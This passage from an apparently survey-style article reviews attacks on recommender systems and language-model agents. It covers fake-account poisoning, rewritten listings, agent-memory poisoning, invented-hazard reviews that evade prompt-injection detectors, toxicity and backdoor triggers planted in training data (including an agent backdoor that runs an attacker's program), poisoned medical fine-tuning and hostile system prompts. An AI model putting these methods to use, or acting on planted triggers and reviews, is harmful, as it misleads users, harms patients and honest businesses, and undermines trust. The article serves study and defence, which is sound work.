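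Solving this problem takes a lot of computation, because every change to F alters the trained model, and the attacker would in principle have to retrain it to see the effect. Clicks are also all or nothing, but gradient methods treat them as quantities that can vary smoothly and round them off at the end, which loses some of the attack's effectiveness.

An outsider normally cannot train the company's real model, so many attackers train their own model, called a surrogate, on similar data and optimise the fake accounts against it. They then inject the accounts into the real system, assuming that the two models will react alike. Other attackers use trial and error. They inject some accounts, check what the system recommends to a few accounts they control, and adjust. One method in the January survey, CopyAttack, copies real people's profiles from another service instead of inventing them.

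Researchers call an attack "black-box" if the attacker cannot see inside the recommender, but they disagree about what else the attacker may know. In the *RecAD* scheme, a black-box attacker has only the feedback from such spy accounts, while one with part of the training data is grey-box. Other researchers call both attackers black-box. This difference in knowledge affects how far a result applies in practice. *Spattack* (2025) objects that several well-known attacks need all or much of the record of who clicked on what, which outsiders rarely have.

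### Fewer accounts, and recommenders that generate

Another objection is that these attacks need too many fake accounts. Earlier attacks often needed fake users equal to at least 1% of the real ones, or 10,000 accounts on a service with a million users. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 0.05%, or 500 accounts, by also promoting a second item, called the "trigger". Few users may have any interest in the target item, so the attacker looks for a trigger that the same users could easily come to like. The attacker uses a surrogate model to find which candidate responds best to a small amount of fake data. The fake accounts then promote the trigger and also choose the target, so the recommender learns to associate the two.

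On Amazon book data with 0.1% fake users, Mao and colleagues' attack put the target item in the top 20 recommendations of 1.14% of real users, while the comparable older attack reached none. With 0.05% fake users, their attack reached 0.38%. If that rate held on a service with a million users, 500 fake accounts would put the item in front of about 3,800 people. Mao and colleagues did not test a service of that size, and one of their datasets has only about 6,000 users, so 0.05% is three accounts. They also left out the checks a real platform makes on new accounts. They assume the attacker has part of the training data, which they consider realistic because companies such as Amazon have released large datasets for research.

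In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked a newer kind of recommender, which generates a short code for the next item piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates words. One such system, OneRec, already runs on major short-video platforms, but the researchers tested only models they had trained themselves on public datasets. Their attacker cannot see the training data but can browse the catalogue, send the recommender a made-up user history and read the list it returns.

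In a simple comparison, 1% of the training histories were fake. Fake histories made of random items followed by the target had almost no effect. When the attacker inserted one popular item just before the target, the rate at which the target appeared in the top 10 rose by 43 percentage points on a dataset of industrial and scientific products, 34 on office products and 10 on short videos. These figures cover only users whose most recent item was the popular one, so they are not comparable with the hit ratios in *IndirectAD*. The recommender can behave normally for everyone else, which makes the attack harder to notice.

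The full method also selects the items that come before the popular one. The attacker queries the recommender to find short histories that already tend to make it suggest the popular item, and prefers histories made of items the recommender often suggests. The method outperformed rival attacks by up to 16.3 points. Earlier work suggests that fake ratings may be somewhat less effective against recommenders that read text, but fake behaviour still works against at least one modern design.

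### Feeds read by AI agents

Some people now let an AI agent browse and like posts for them. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, September 2026) shows how an attacker could take over such an agent's feed without creating fake users or ratings. The attacker publishes a set of posts, and the agent's own likes then change what the recommender shows it.

The attack exploits a scoring rule from OASIS, a simulator of social networks. The rule multiplies a post's similarity to the user's profile by 1 plus its average similarity to the last few posts the user liked. Suppose that, without this multiplier, a post needs a similarity of 0.80 to the profile to be a candidate for the feed, so an attacker's post with 0.70 would be excluded. If the user has just liked several of the attacker's earlier posts, and the new one has an average similarity of 0.95 to them, it scores 0.70 × 1.95 = 1.365. An ordinary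 post with a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and 0.60 to the liked posts scores less, at 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28.

The attacker therefore writes a chain of posts in five stages. The first stage closely matches the user's profile, and each later stage matches it a little less. Each like helps the next stage get into the feed. The drift has a limit because the multiplier can at most double a post's score. With a threshold of 0.80, the limit under Xing and colleagues' formula is a similarity of about 0.59.

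The researchers tested the attack on 50 simulated users, with 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 from the attacker. In each of 400 rounds, an agent saw ten posts and could like any of them. Posts from the last stage took an average of 179 to 247 rounds to first make up half the feed, depending on which of six language models was used. Between 48 and 68 of the attacker's 200 posts became candidates even though their similarity to the profile was too low to qualify them on its own, and the agents liked 32 to 57 of these. The attack succeeded even with models that liked the attacker's posts no more often than ordinary ones. It also worked in a test with OpenClaw, a widely available personal agent, which the researchers restricted to liking posts, refreshing the feed or doing nothing.

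The simulation made the attack easier than it would be on a real network. The attacker knew each user's biography and wrote about a tenth of all the posts. Xing and colleagues also removed the effects of other users' likes and of a post's age. The gradual chain helped but was not always necessary. With a single stage of distant posts, 40 of the 50 users still received some. Recommenders that train on behaviour, as X's does, work differently and would need their own tests.

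### When is a promoted item harmful?

A push attack is unfair to honest sellers whatever it promotes, because it takes customers from them. It can also harm the people who receive the recommendation, depending on the item and what they do with it. The hit ratio doesn't measure this harm, so it could be the same for a dull novel and the faulty heater.

The techniques above would work well for promoting a harmful item. The heater's seller could link it to a popular, safe heater so that the recommender shows it to people about to buy a heater. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) describes fake profiles that add a persuasive written review to each rating, which could also help convince buyers.

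Health misinformation does most of its damage to a small group. Suppose a video tells people with diabetes to replace insulin with a diet. If 10,000 of a service's million users watch videos about diabetes and 30% of them are recommended it, the overall hit ratio is only 0.3%, but the video could kill any of the 3,000 people it reaches. To spread extremist material, an attacker might have fake users visit both a recruitment video and popular gaming videos so that the recommender shows them together, or use a chain of posts that leads from a user's ordinary interests to the extremist material. A nuke attack can injure people too, for example by burying a product recall or sound medical advice.

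None of the studies cited here tested items like these. The table shows what they promoted and what harm they had in mind.

| Study | What it promoted | Harm it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Lam and Riedl | 22 films | Users waste time and money on bad items |
| Burke and colleagues | A book, in an invented example | A buyer is disappointed |
| Yang and colleagues | Random items on live services | Attackers gain views and sales, or bury a competitor's item |
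| Mao and colleagues | Ordinary items from shopping, game and film datasets | Misinformation and political agendas, as possible motives |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary products and short videos | Damage to a platform's integrity, safety and fairness |
| Xing and colleagues | Posts that drift from a user's profile | The attacker's posts crowd out normal ones |

The surveys make stronger claims but add no tests of harmful items. Nguyen and colleagues warn that poisoning can manipulate popular belief, and the June 2024 survey suggests that targeted misinformation could threaten the stability of society. These consequences are plausible, but the evidence covers only what the systems recommend, not how those recommendations affect people or society.

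The results should carry over to harmful items. A recommender that knows each item only by an identification number and a record of clicks cannot distinguish a faulty heater from a sound one, so the same fake data should promote either one. A successful attack may also lead real customers to rate the item too highly. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people shifted their ratings towards the prediction they saw, even when someone had manipulated it.

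But harmful items also attract opposition that the ordinary items used in tests do not. Buyers leave angry reviews, viewers report videos, and moderators remove listings. In the heater example, every real rating of 1 raises the number of fake accounts the attacker needs. This protection is weakest for new listings and for harm that people don't recognise. Someone who feels better after a week on the insulin-free diet may like the video. Researchers could safely test part of this by simulating attacks that promote recalled products in stored shopping data, and checking whether the products' existing bad ratings made them harder to promote.

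## How can planted text mislead a recommender built on a language model?

A recommender built on a language model ranks items from written material, so a seller can move an item up the list by changing what its listing says. In their survey of trustworthy recommendation, Wang and colleagues explain that these systems often put a user's preferences, past choices and candidate items into words and ask the model to recommend from them. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Get the Agents Drunk*, write the process as a formula:

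R = f(P ⊕ m ⊕ M ⊕ C)

The language model f takes one prompt and produces a ranking R. The prompt joins (⊕) the operator's instructions P, a description of the user m, the text M of items the user chose before, and the text C of the candidate items. An item's seller writes part of C for every user who might see the item.

Suppose the seller of the faulty electric heater adds a sentence to the description claiming that a laboratory has certified it as safe, instead of faking ratings. The model receives this as information about the product, and perhaps nothing else in the prompt contradicts it. The sentence takes effect the next time the model reads the listing, without any retraining. Merchants usually maintain their own titles and descriptions, as *GuardAgent* notes, so the seller may not need fake accounts.

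### Reworded titles

In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed was the first attack of this kind. They changed only product titles, after the recommenders had finished training. They tested four recommenders on Amazon data for beauty products, toys and sports goods, and promoted a random tenth of the items.

Adding words of praise to the titles did not help. In Recformer, one of the four recommenders, it cut the items' exposure by about 15% on two datasets and made no difference on the third. Using GPT-3.5 to rewrite the titles to attract customers worked a little better, raising exposure by 4% to 27%.

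Automated search worked much better. A program replaces a word with a similar one, checks how the recommender's score for the item changes, and keeps the replacements that raise it. One such method, TextFooler, increased the share of users who had a given beauty product in their top 50 recommendations from 0.46% to 2.84%. It changed fewer than four words per title on average and queried the recommender about 104 times per title.

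Profile injection did not raise exposure in a separate test on the beauty data. Exposure was 0.45% without an attack, between 0.40% and 0.43% with four kinds of fake user, and 1.89% with TextFooler.

The attack program in these experiments could query the recommender repeatedly and see its scores, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge would be difficult on a large commercial service. The reworded titles also worked on another recommender only when both used the same underlying language model. Later researchers tried to remove the need for repeated queries and visible scores.

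### Changing the text and the clicks together

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, assume that the attacker can see neither the model nor the operator's instructions. The attacker can see a fifth of the recorded user behaviour, query the recommender a limited number of times, rewrite the target's title and open fake accounts equal to 2% of the real ones. Their method, PUDA, has four steps:

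1. GPT-4o guesses the hidden instructions from examples of what users chose next. A program scores each guess by how well a small substitute model predicts those choices with it, then combines and alters the best guesses until the score stops improving.
2. The attacker trains the substitute with the best guess, using the visible data and the real recommender's answers to some altered histories.
3. The substitute shows which items the real recommender probably favours, including some obscure ones. GPT-4o rewrites the target's title in the style of these items and of popular ones.
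4. Each fake account receives a history that begins with a popular item, resembles real behaviour and favours the target.

In one example, the new title of an eyebrow pencil added that it was long-wearing and how much it weighed. PUDA checks that the new title stays close to the old one in meaning and wording, but it doesn't check whether added details are true.

The recommender under attack used a three-billion-parameter version of Llama, and the attack targeted five of the least popular items in each dataset. On Amazon beauty data, PUDA raised the hit ratio for the top 10 from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, or from about 4 users to about 16 out of 40,226. On data from the game store Steam, the hit ratio for the top 50 rose from 0.084% to 0.164%. On data from the book site Goodreads, no target reached anyone's top 10 with or without the attack, and in the top 50 PUDA only matched a cruder method that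 inserts punctuation into titles. Keeping the prompt secret therefore does not rule out an attack, but this one only slightly increased how often these very unpopular items were recommended.

### False claims in an agent's memory

Some experimental recommenders give every user and every item an agent with a memory written in ordinary language. When a user chooses an item, the language model compares that choice with the one it had predicted, then rewrites the user's and the item's memories. The item's memory fills with accounts of who liked it and why, and the model reads these accounts when it next considers the item for someone else.

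DrunkAgent, an attack by Yang and colleagues, edits only the target item's description. Part of the new text promotes the item. The rest is meant to confuse the item's agent so that it fails to update its memory properly, which leaves the promotional claims in place. If the item were dangerous, the agent might also fail to record that buyers had been hurt. The attacker can develop the text without querying the real system, by using a substitute recommender built on Llama 3. There, the text must make the item outrank popular competitors for a user with very general tastes.

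Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Virus Cascade*, later tested DrunkAgent on three recommenders that ran on GPT-4o-mini. With data on CDs and vinyl records, the attack put the target item in the top 20 for 38% of users in one system, but for only 1% and 3% in the other two. *Virus Cascade* argues that attacks like DrunkAgent don't capture a larger danger, because a claim in one agent's memory can spread to other agents.

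To measure the spread, the researchers added one artificial user whose memory contained four rare phrases about music, then removed this user after the first of five rounds of choices. By the fifth round, 38% of the 100 genuine users had at least one of the phrases in their memories, compared with 2% in a run without the artificial user. Although the system rewrote each memory in every round, about 80% of the affected memories still contained a phrase in later rounds.

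The claim spread through shared items. Among users who had an item in common with the artificial user, 34% ended up with a memory that expressed the claim, compared with 26% of users one step further away and 7% of the rest. When the artificial user made the same choices without the phrases in its memory, nobody adopted the claim. However, the researchers wrote the phrases directly into the artificial user's memory, which an outsider cannot do.

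VirusCascade, the attack that Hao and colleagues built on this finding, needs only the access any merchant has and a few fake accounts. A language model reads the listings of popular products and summarises why people like them, citing reasons such as comfort or durability. It then rewrites the target product's description around the reasons that could plausibly apply. The fake users, equal to 5% of the real ones, move from popular items to the target through a believable sequence of at most six choices. The attacker then does nothing more, and the recommender itself writes the target's supposed merits into its agents' memories.

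The researchers focused on CDs and films, and each test had 100 real users and five fake ones. Averaged over three recommenders and both datasets, VirusCascade put the target in the top 20 for 38.4% of users. The best rival attack in each setting averaged 19.9%. Both parts of the attack mattered. In one system, the share of users reached on the CD data fell from 37.4% to 13.1% when the fake users chose at random, and to 7.1% when the description was not changed.

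These percentages are less alarming than they look because each recommender ranked only about 100 candidates. An item in a random position would reach the top 20 for about a fifth of users, so VirusCascade did roughly twice as well as chance, and its best rivals did no better than chance. A real shop has millions of products, most of which never become candidates. The effect also weakened when the researchers kept five fake users and increased the number of real ones to 500.

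The rewritten descriptions would be hard to spot. Twenty people who didn't know which descriptions were genuine flagged 21.9% of VirusCascade's as manipulated, compared with 19.3% of the originals.

### Recommenders that also look at pictures

Multimodal recommenders process an item's picture as well as its text. They first compress both, so some details disappear before the model compares the candidates. Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *C3H* that details are most likely to affect the ranking if they survive compression and appear in both the text and the picture. A seller can exploit this without querying the recommender.

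The method uses CLIP, a public model that measures how well a phrase matches an image, to score each phrase in the listing on two counts:

survival = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − V)

agreement = A(text) × A(image)

C is how central the phrase is to the text, and V is how much of the image model's attention falls on the matching part of the picture. Survival is high if either is high. For example, with C = 0.2 and V = 0.7, it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.76. Agreement is high only if the phrase is prominent in the text and matches the picture. C3H normally ranks the phrases by survival and by agreement, multiplies the two ranks and picks the best phrase. It moves that phrase to the front of the text, deletes some other words, and crops or brightens the picture to emphasise the same feature.

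C3H never adds a word, so a moderator checking the edited text for false claims might find none. But the words it marks for deletion include those with a negative tone, which could be part of a safety warning on a hazardous product's listing.

The main tests used VIP5, a multimodal recommender, with 1,000 users in each setting. On MicroLens, a collection of Chinese short videos, C3H put the target in the top 20 for about 27% of users. On Amazon beauty products, the figure was 3% or 6%, depending on the form of the prompt. The same edited listings reached between 5% and 19% of users when tested against a recommender based on another model, Qwen2-VL.

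The MicroLens result comes from only nine videos, all chosen because they appeared in nobody's top 20 before the attack. Fifteen other attacks, including one that just added random fake users, raised the same videos to between 15% and 20%. Items that start this low may rise after almost any disturbance, so C3H's lead of about eight percentage points over the best alternative is the more informative figure.

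### An invented safety hazard

The attacks so far mostly make the target look better. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) made the target's competitors look dangerous. They tested AI agents that read a page of reviews and listings and recommend a provider. The attacker posts reviews that invent a hazard at legitimate providers, such as a lapsed certification, and recommend the attacker's business. The reviews contain no instructions to the agent. Zendel and colleagues call the effect "voluntary servitude" because the agent reaches the attacker's conclusion through its own reasoning about safety.

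The tests covered ten kinds of travel service, including diving centres, taxis, surf schools and food tours, with 50 customer requests for each. The attacker's business was fictitious, and its reviews made up a quarter of those on each page. The attack succeeded if the agent named this business as its only or main recommendation.

| What the attacker planted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Commands to the model (prompt injection) | 66.0% |
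| Reviews describing an invented safety hazard | 60.4% |
| Reviews accusing the providers of unethical conduct | 8.2% |
| Reviews that only praised the attacker's company | 6.8% |
| Nothing | 0.7% |

Each comparison kept the number of planted reviews and their place on the page the same, so the difference comes from their content. An accusation of misconduct was not clearly more effective than simple praise, since the gap between 8.2% and 6.8% could easily be chance. The invented hazard was more effective than the accusation for all ten kinds of service and on all four models used for that comparison, by 23 to 84 percentage points.

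Zendel and colleagues tested two other kinds of false review on all six of their models. One claimed that an official body had endorsed the attacker's company, and the other compared its service favourably with its rivals'.

| Model | Invented hazard | Favourable comparison | Invented endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
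| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

The false hazard worked fairly often even on Claude Haiku 4.5, which mostly resisted the other two lies, though on most models another lie worked better. When an operator is unsafe, a false endorsement may be more dangerous than a false hazard, because it could persuade an agent that somebody has inspected the boats or the brakes.

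The hazard worked mainly by leading the agent to rule out a legitimate provider, which happened in 97% to 99% of successful attacks on four of the models and 70% to 75% on the other two. With favourable comparisons, the agent usually kept every provider in consideration and ranked the attacker's first. Another language model scored the answers. A person who rechecked 100 of them agreed with it in 90 cases on whether the attack had succeeded, but less often on the agent's reasons, so the elimination figures are less certain than the success rates.

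The attack often succeeded with only a few fake reviews. On a page of 120 reviews for jeep tours, four planted reviews succeeded 74% of the time, and 32, about a quarter of the page, succeeded 78% of the time. Most of the evidence on the effect of adding reviews comes from Grok 4.3, whose rate was 52% with four and 64% with 32, because Gemini chose the attacker's company almost every time regardless of the number. The researchers did not report a test with only one planted review. Less specific reviews may need to be more numerous to work. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) warns that reviews containing no facts about a product can still distort an agent's ranking through repetition.

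Hazard reviews also get past software that looks for commands. ProtectAI's commercial detector let through all of the hazard reviews and 54% of the prompt injections. Another, Lakera Guard, let through 78% of the hazard reviews and 16% of the prompt injections. If attacks that Lakera Guard would block are counted as failures, the success rate is 47.1% for hazard reviews and 10.6% for prompt injections.

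Zendel and colleagues then put a page about fictitious operators online and asked four browser assistants for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack. After reading the hazard reviews, Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's company every time, Perplexity's Comet in 60% of trials, and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. Prompt injection succeeded in 20% of trials with Edge and never with Comet or Codex. Brave's assistant chose the attacker's company every time under both attacks. In these trials the assistant opened the poisoned page directly. When an agent first had to find its pages through a search, overall success ranged from 1% to 57%, depending on the search method.

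### Requiring corroboration

As a remedy, Zendel and colleagues instructed the agent to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources make it, or if the accounts are very similar in wording, timing or structure. The agent may mention an unverified claim, but it may not rule out a provider until an independent source supports the claim.

They tested the rule on three models and three kinds of service, with 450 answers in all. The attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6% overall, to about 1% on Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and to 8.7% on Gemini. The agent ruled out a legitimate provider because of the hazard in 4.0% of answers, down from 90.9%. The planted reviews stayed the same throughout. An attacker who knew about the rule could spread the story across more sites and vary the wording, which the researchers did not test.

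Zendel and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine warning from a single source must also wait for corroboration, but they have not measured the resulting harm, which could be large. If a fault injures one customer in a hundred, and injured and uninjured customers are equally likely to write reviews, about one review in a hundred will describe the injury. Under the rule, that counts as an unverified claim from a small minority. Ten passengers hurt on the same boat trip might all post similar accounts in the same week, which is also what a coordinated attack looks like. A news report or an inspector's notice could confirm their story, but neither may exist for a small operator.

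The customer would lose less if the agent kept the provider in its list and passed on the unverified warning. Under the rule, the agents still mentioned the hazard in 98.4% of cases, but these mentions were scored in the model's reasoning, which a customer may never see, so the figure does not show how many customers would have received the warning.

### Promotion and injury

None of these studies measured injury to users. The experiments on titles, memories and pictures counted how often an item appeared in users' lists or how strongly the model favoured it. The items they promoted were ordinary products and videos. Hao and colleagues give the example of a merchant who wants to sell a sleep aid of doubtful effectiveness, but they did not test this case.

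Zendel and colleagues went further by measuring the agent's choice, which matters because some agents then book or buy what they choose. They note that an attacker could steer people to a fraudulent service or an unsafe operator, but they tested only the commercial case, so their results are mainly evidence of harm to honest businesses. Without the corroboration rule, agents ruled out a legitimate provider over an invented hazard in 90.9% of answers but recommended the attacker's company in only 68.4%. An honest firm can therefore lose a customer because of a false story even when the attacker gains nothing.

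*SafeGEO* (2026) comes closest to measuring harm to the user. It tested 22 ways of manipulating the product pages that a shopping agent retrieves, and found that agents could select products unsuited to the user's needs. Such products can waste a buyer's money, but the study did not follow any buyers.

These results are harder to extend to dangerous products than the results on fake ratings were, because a language model that reads the reviews may find a buyer's report that the heater's plug smoked. The model's sensitivity to hazards, which the false reviews exploit, would then protect the customer. A dishonest seller could respond by inventing worse faults in rival heaters. The corroboration rule would help the agent dismiss those claims, but it would apply equally to the one true report about the plug.

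## How can training data or hidden instructions make a chatbot harmful?

An attacker can make a chatbot harmful before anyone asks it a question, by poisoning its training text or deploying it with hostile instructions. Someone who then asks it for advice has no odd listing or web page to notice, because the problem is in the chatbot itself. Other attackers leave the chatbot unchanged and search for harmless-looking questions that make it respond abusively.

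### Chatbots that learn from conversations

In dialog-based learning, an operator regularly fine-tunes a chatbot on its recent conversations, which costs less than collecting new dialogue. The model learns to imitate users' replies to the previous few turns. Operators don't train it on its own replies, because that would reinforce its mistakes. Anyone with a user account can therefore write part of the training data for the next version. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn this way, but soon removed it from Twitter after users taught it to be abusive.

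In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) measured how much abuse chatbots could learn from such an attack. They used two chatbots that are tiny by today's standards, DD-BART with 140 million parameters and BlenderBot with 400 million. Facebook had trained BlenderBot on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy. Other chatbots played the honest users, while an automated malicious user wrote abuse in a chosen share of the conversations. The abuse came either from a collection of toxic tweets or from a language model that tailored it to the conversation.

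After one round of fine-tuning, the researchers gave each chatbot 1,000 clean and 1,000 toxic inputs and counted the toxic replies. The table shows the result for the most effective way of writing the abuse in each case.

| Conversations with injected abuse | DD-BART, clean inputs | DD-BART, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, clean inputs | BlenderBot, toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
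| 1% | 0.1% | 13.8% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 31.8% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 43.2% |

Later work cites this study for the claim that only 1% of the training data needs to be toxic for the attack to work. That holds for users who had already sent the chatbot something toxic, since up to 14% of the replies they got were toxic, but polite users would have gotten a toxic reply at most once in 500. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the software that counted toxic replies was set to avoid false alarms and caught only about two-thirds of the toxic text in its own tests.

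Weeks and colleagues also planted backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. The malicious user sent a harmless message containing a trigger word, then answered the chatbot's reply with abuse. With 10% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of inputs that contained the trigger and 1.3% of those that did not. Under the same attack, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to only 6.5% of inputs with the trigger, but the rate rose to 71% when the injected abuse was more repetitive. The researchers warn that an attacker could make a chatbot bully a particular group, such as people who express certain political beliefs, by choosing a trigger that the group tends to use.

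The attacker needs only user accounts and a chatbot whose operator trains it on user conversations. The attack harms people who use the chatbot later. The experiment did not include the checks a company might make on accounts, and its simulated users may not talk like real ones.

Fine-tuning can also make a safety-trained model produce toxic replies. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat on a dataset in which 30% of the examples were toxic. The model's rate of toxic replies to toxic inputs rose from 8.8% to 50.8%, while its rate for non-toxic inputs stayed near zero.

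### Fine-tuning on bad medical advice

Unlike an abusive response, a dangerous prescription may be impossible for a patient to recognise. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on models that were given notes on real hospital patients and asked for advice on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. One attack fine-tuned the models on deliberately harmful answers, and the other gave them malicious instructions.

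| Condition | GPT-4o: recommends vaccine | GPT-4o: recommends dangerous drug combination | Llama 3.3 70B: recommends vaccine | Llama 3.3 70B: recommends dangerous drug combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.1% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean answers | 99.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned answers | 20.4% | 60.2% | 12.9% | 94.5% |
| Malicious instructions | 6.5% | 61.2% | 2.5% | 86.0% |

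The attacked models also recommended more unnecessary scans. GPT-4o suggested an MRI scan for 97% of patients after poisoned fine-tuning, compared with 46% after clean fine-tuning. Needless scans cost money and can delay other patients' care, although they are less dangerous than a bad drug combination.

A hospital that tested the poisoned models on standard medical exams would probably not have noticed the attack. On MedQA, a common set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o scored 80.8% after fine-tuning on clean drug-advice data and 80.2% after fine-tuning on the poisoned version. The exams measure general medical knowledge, which the attack barely changed.

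The attack needed a large proportion of poisoned examples and became more successful as that proportion rose, so adding a few bad answers to a large dataset would have had much less effect. The most likely attacker is therefore someone who supplies much of the fine-tuning data or carries out the fine-tuning, such as a dishonest contractor. The people harmed are the patients, whether they ask the chatbot themselves or their doctor relies on it.

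### Medical misinformation in pre-training data

An outsider can reach pre-training data much more easily, by publishing on the web. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues tested whether this could make a model's medical answers dangerous. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training dataset, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. *Poison the AI Well*, an article on the technology news site Futurism, reports that the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, using about 2,000 articles, and harmful content rose by 4.8%.

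That increase is small compared with the results of poisoned fine-tuning. But this vaccine misinformation needs no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about vaccines. It is also quick to produce, since the team generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The researchers showed that an attacker could hide such articles in a web page's code, where visitors would not see them but software collecting training data might.

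As in the fine-tuning experiments, popular medical benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned. The team therefore tested software that screens answers by comparing a model's medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. In a simulation, the software caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. This figure does not count false alarms, so a screen that flagged every answer would score 100%.

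### How many documents does an attacker need?

If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, attacking a large model takes a lot of text. The articles in the vaccine experiment contained about 500 tokens each. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 110 million tokens, or about 220,000 such articles. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, a larger training set does not increase the amount of text required.

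Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found evidence that an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

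The attack worked on every size of model tested with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

**The 250 documents made the model produce gibberish, not harmful advice.** Users who receive gibberish lose a useful answer but are unlikely to act on what they read, so the attack mainly affects availability. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

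They found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model would comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This backdoor helps a user who knows the trigger, so, as with a jailbreak, anyone harmed would usually be someone else.

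*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor planted in pre-training can survive the later training that turns a model into a product, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

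In one version, the trigger was a type of file path that could appear in a user's ordinary request. Given 32 attempts at each test request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once for 92.7% of the requests. The middle model did so for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they scored close to clean models on ordinary tests.

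The main experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But the largest model still issued the command in some tests when only 0.0005% of the training tokens, or about 500,000, were poisoned. The command lets a stranger run programs on someone's computer, which could harm the owner, but the planted behaviour was again not harmful advice.

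### Getting the poison into the training data

These experiments put the poison directly into the dataset. A real attacker has to get it past the software that collects and filters web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They inserted comments into saved copies of pages, so no live site received any poison, and multiplied three probabilities:

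P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final dataset would thus have to try to poison about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. They ruled out online advertisements as an alternative because the crawler does not save their text.

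The estimate may be too favourable to the attacker. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not have the effect of 250 documents. Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. So a false medical claim in normal prose may be more likely to reach the model than the gibberish used in the 250-document attack.

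Malicious training data that reaches a model may not have a lasting effect. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Pfizer and Moderna. The models learned the preference, but later training on clean conversations weakened it, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

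In contrast, Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger in larger models. This may be because their backdoor affected behavior in a rare situation, which the clean training never corrected, whereas a general preference comes up in many ordinary conversations. The two studies also used different models, data and measures of success, so it is unclear which trend would apply to dangerous medical advice.

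An attacker who poisons pre-training data needs no account with the developer and no access to its systems. But they must publish a lot of text and wait for someone to train on it, without knowing which pages the developer will keep. The attack could harm users of any model trained on the poisoned text, including models from companies the attacker never considered. None of these experiments covers the whole process, from putting text on live web pages to a large commercial chatbot giving dangerous advice.

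### Hostile instructions from the deployer

A company or individual who deploys a chatbot can make it harmful much more directly, by writing hostile instructions in the system prompt. Users see only the chat window, not these instructions, and the site may look like a clinic's. The attack exploits the model's ability to follow its deployer's instructions, which honest businesses such as banks and pharmacies need for their own assistants. Training a model to put those instructions above other text gives no protection when the deployer is the attacker.

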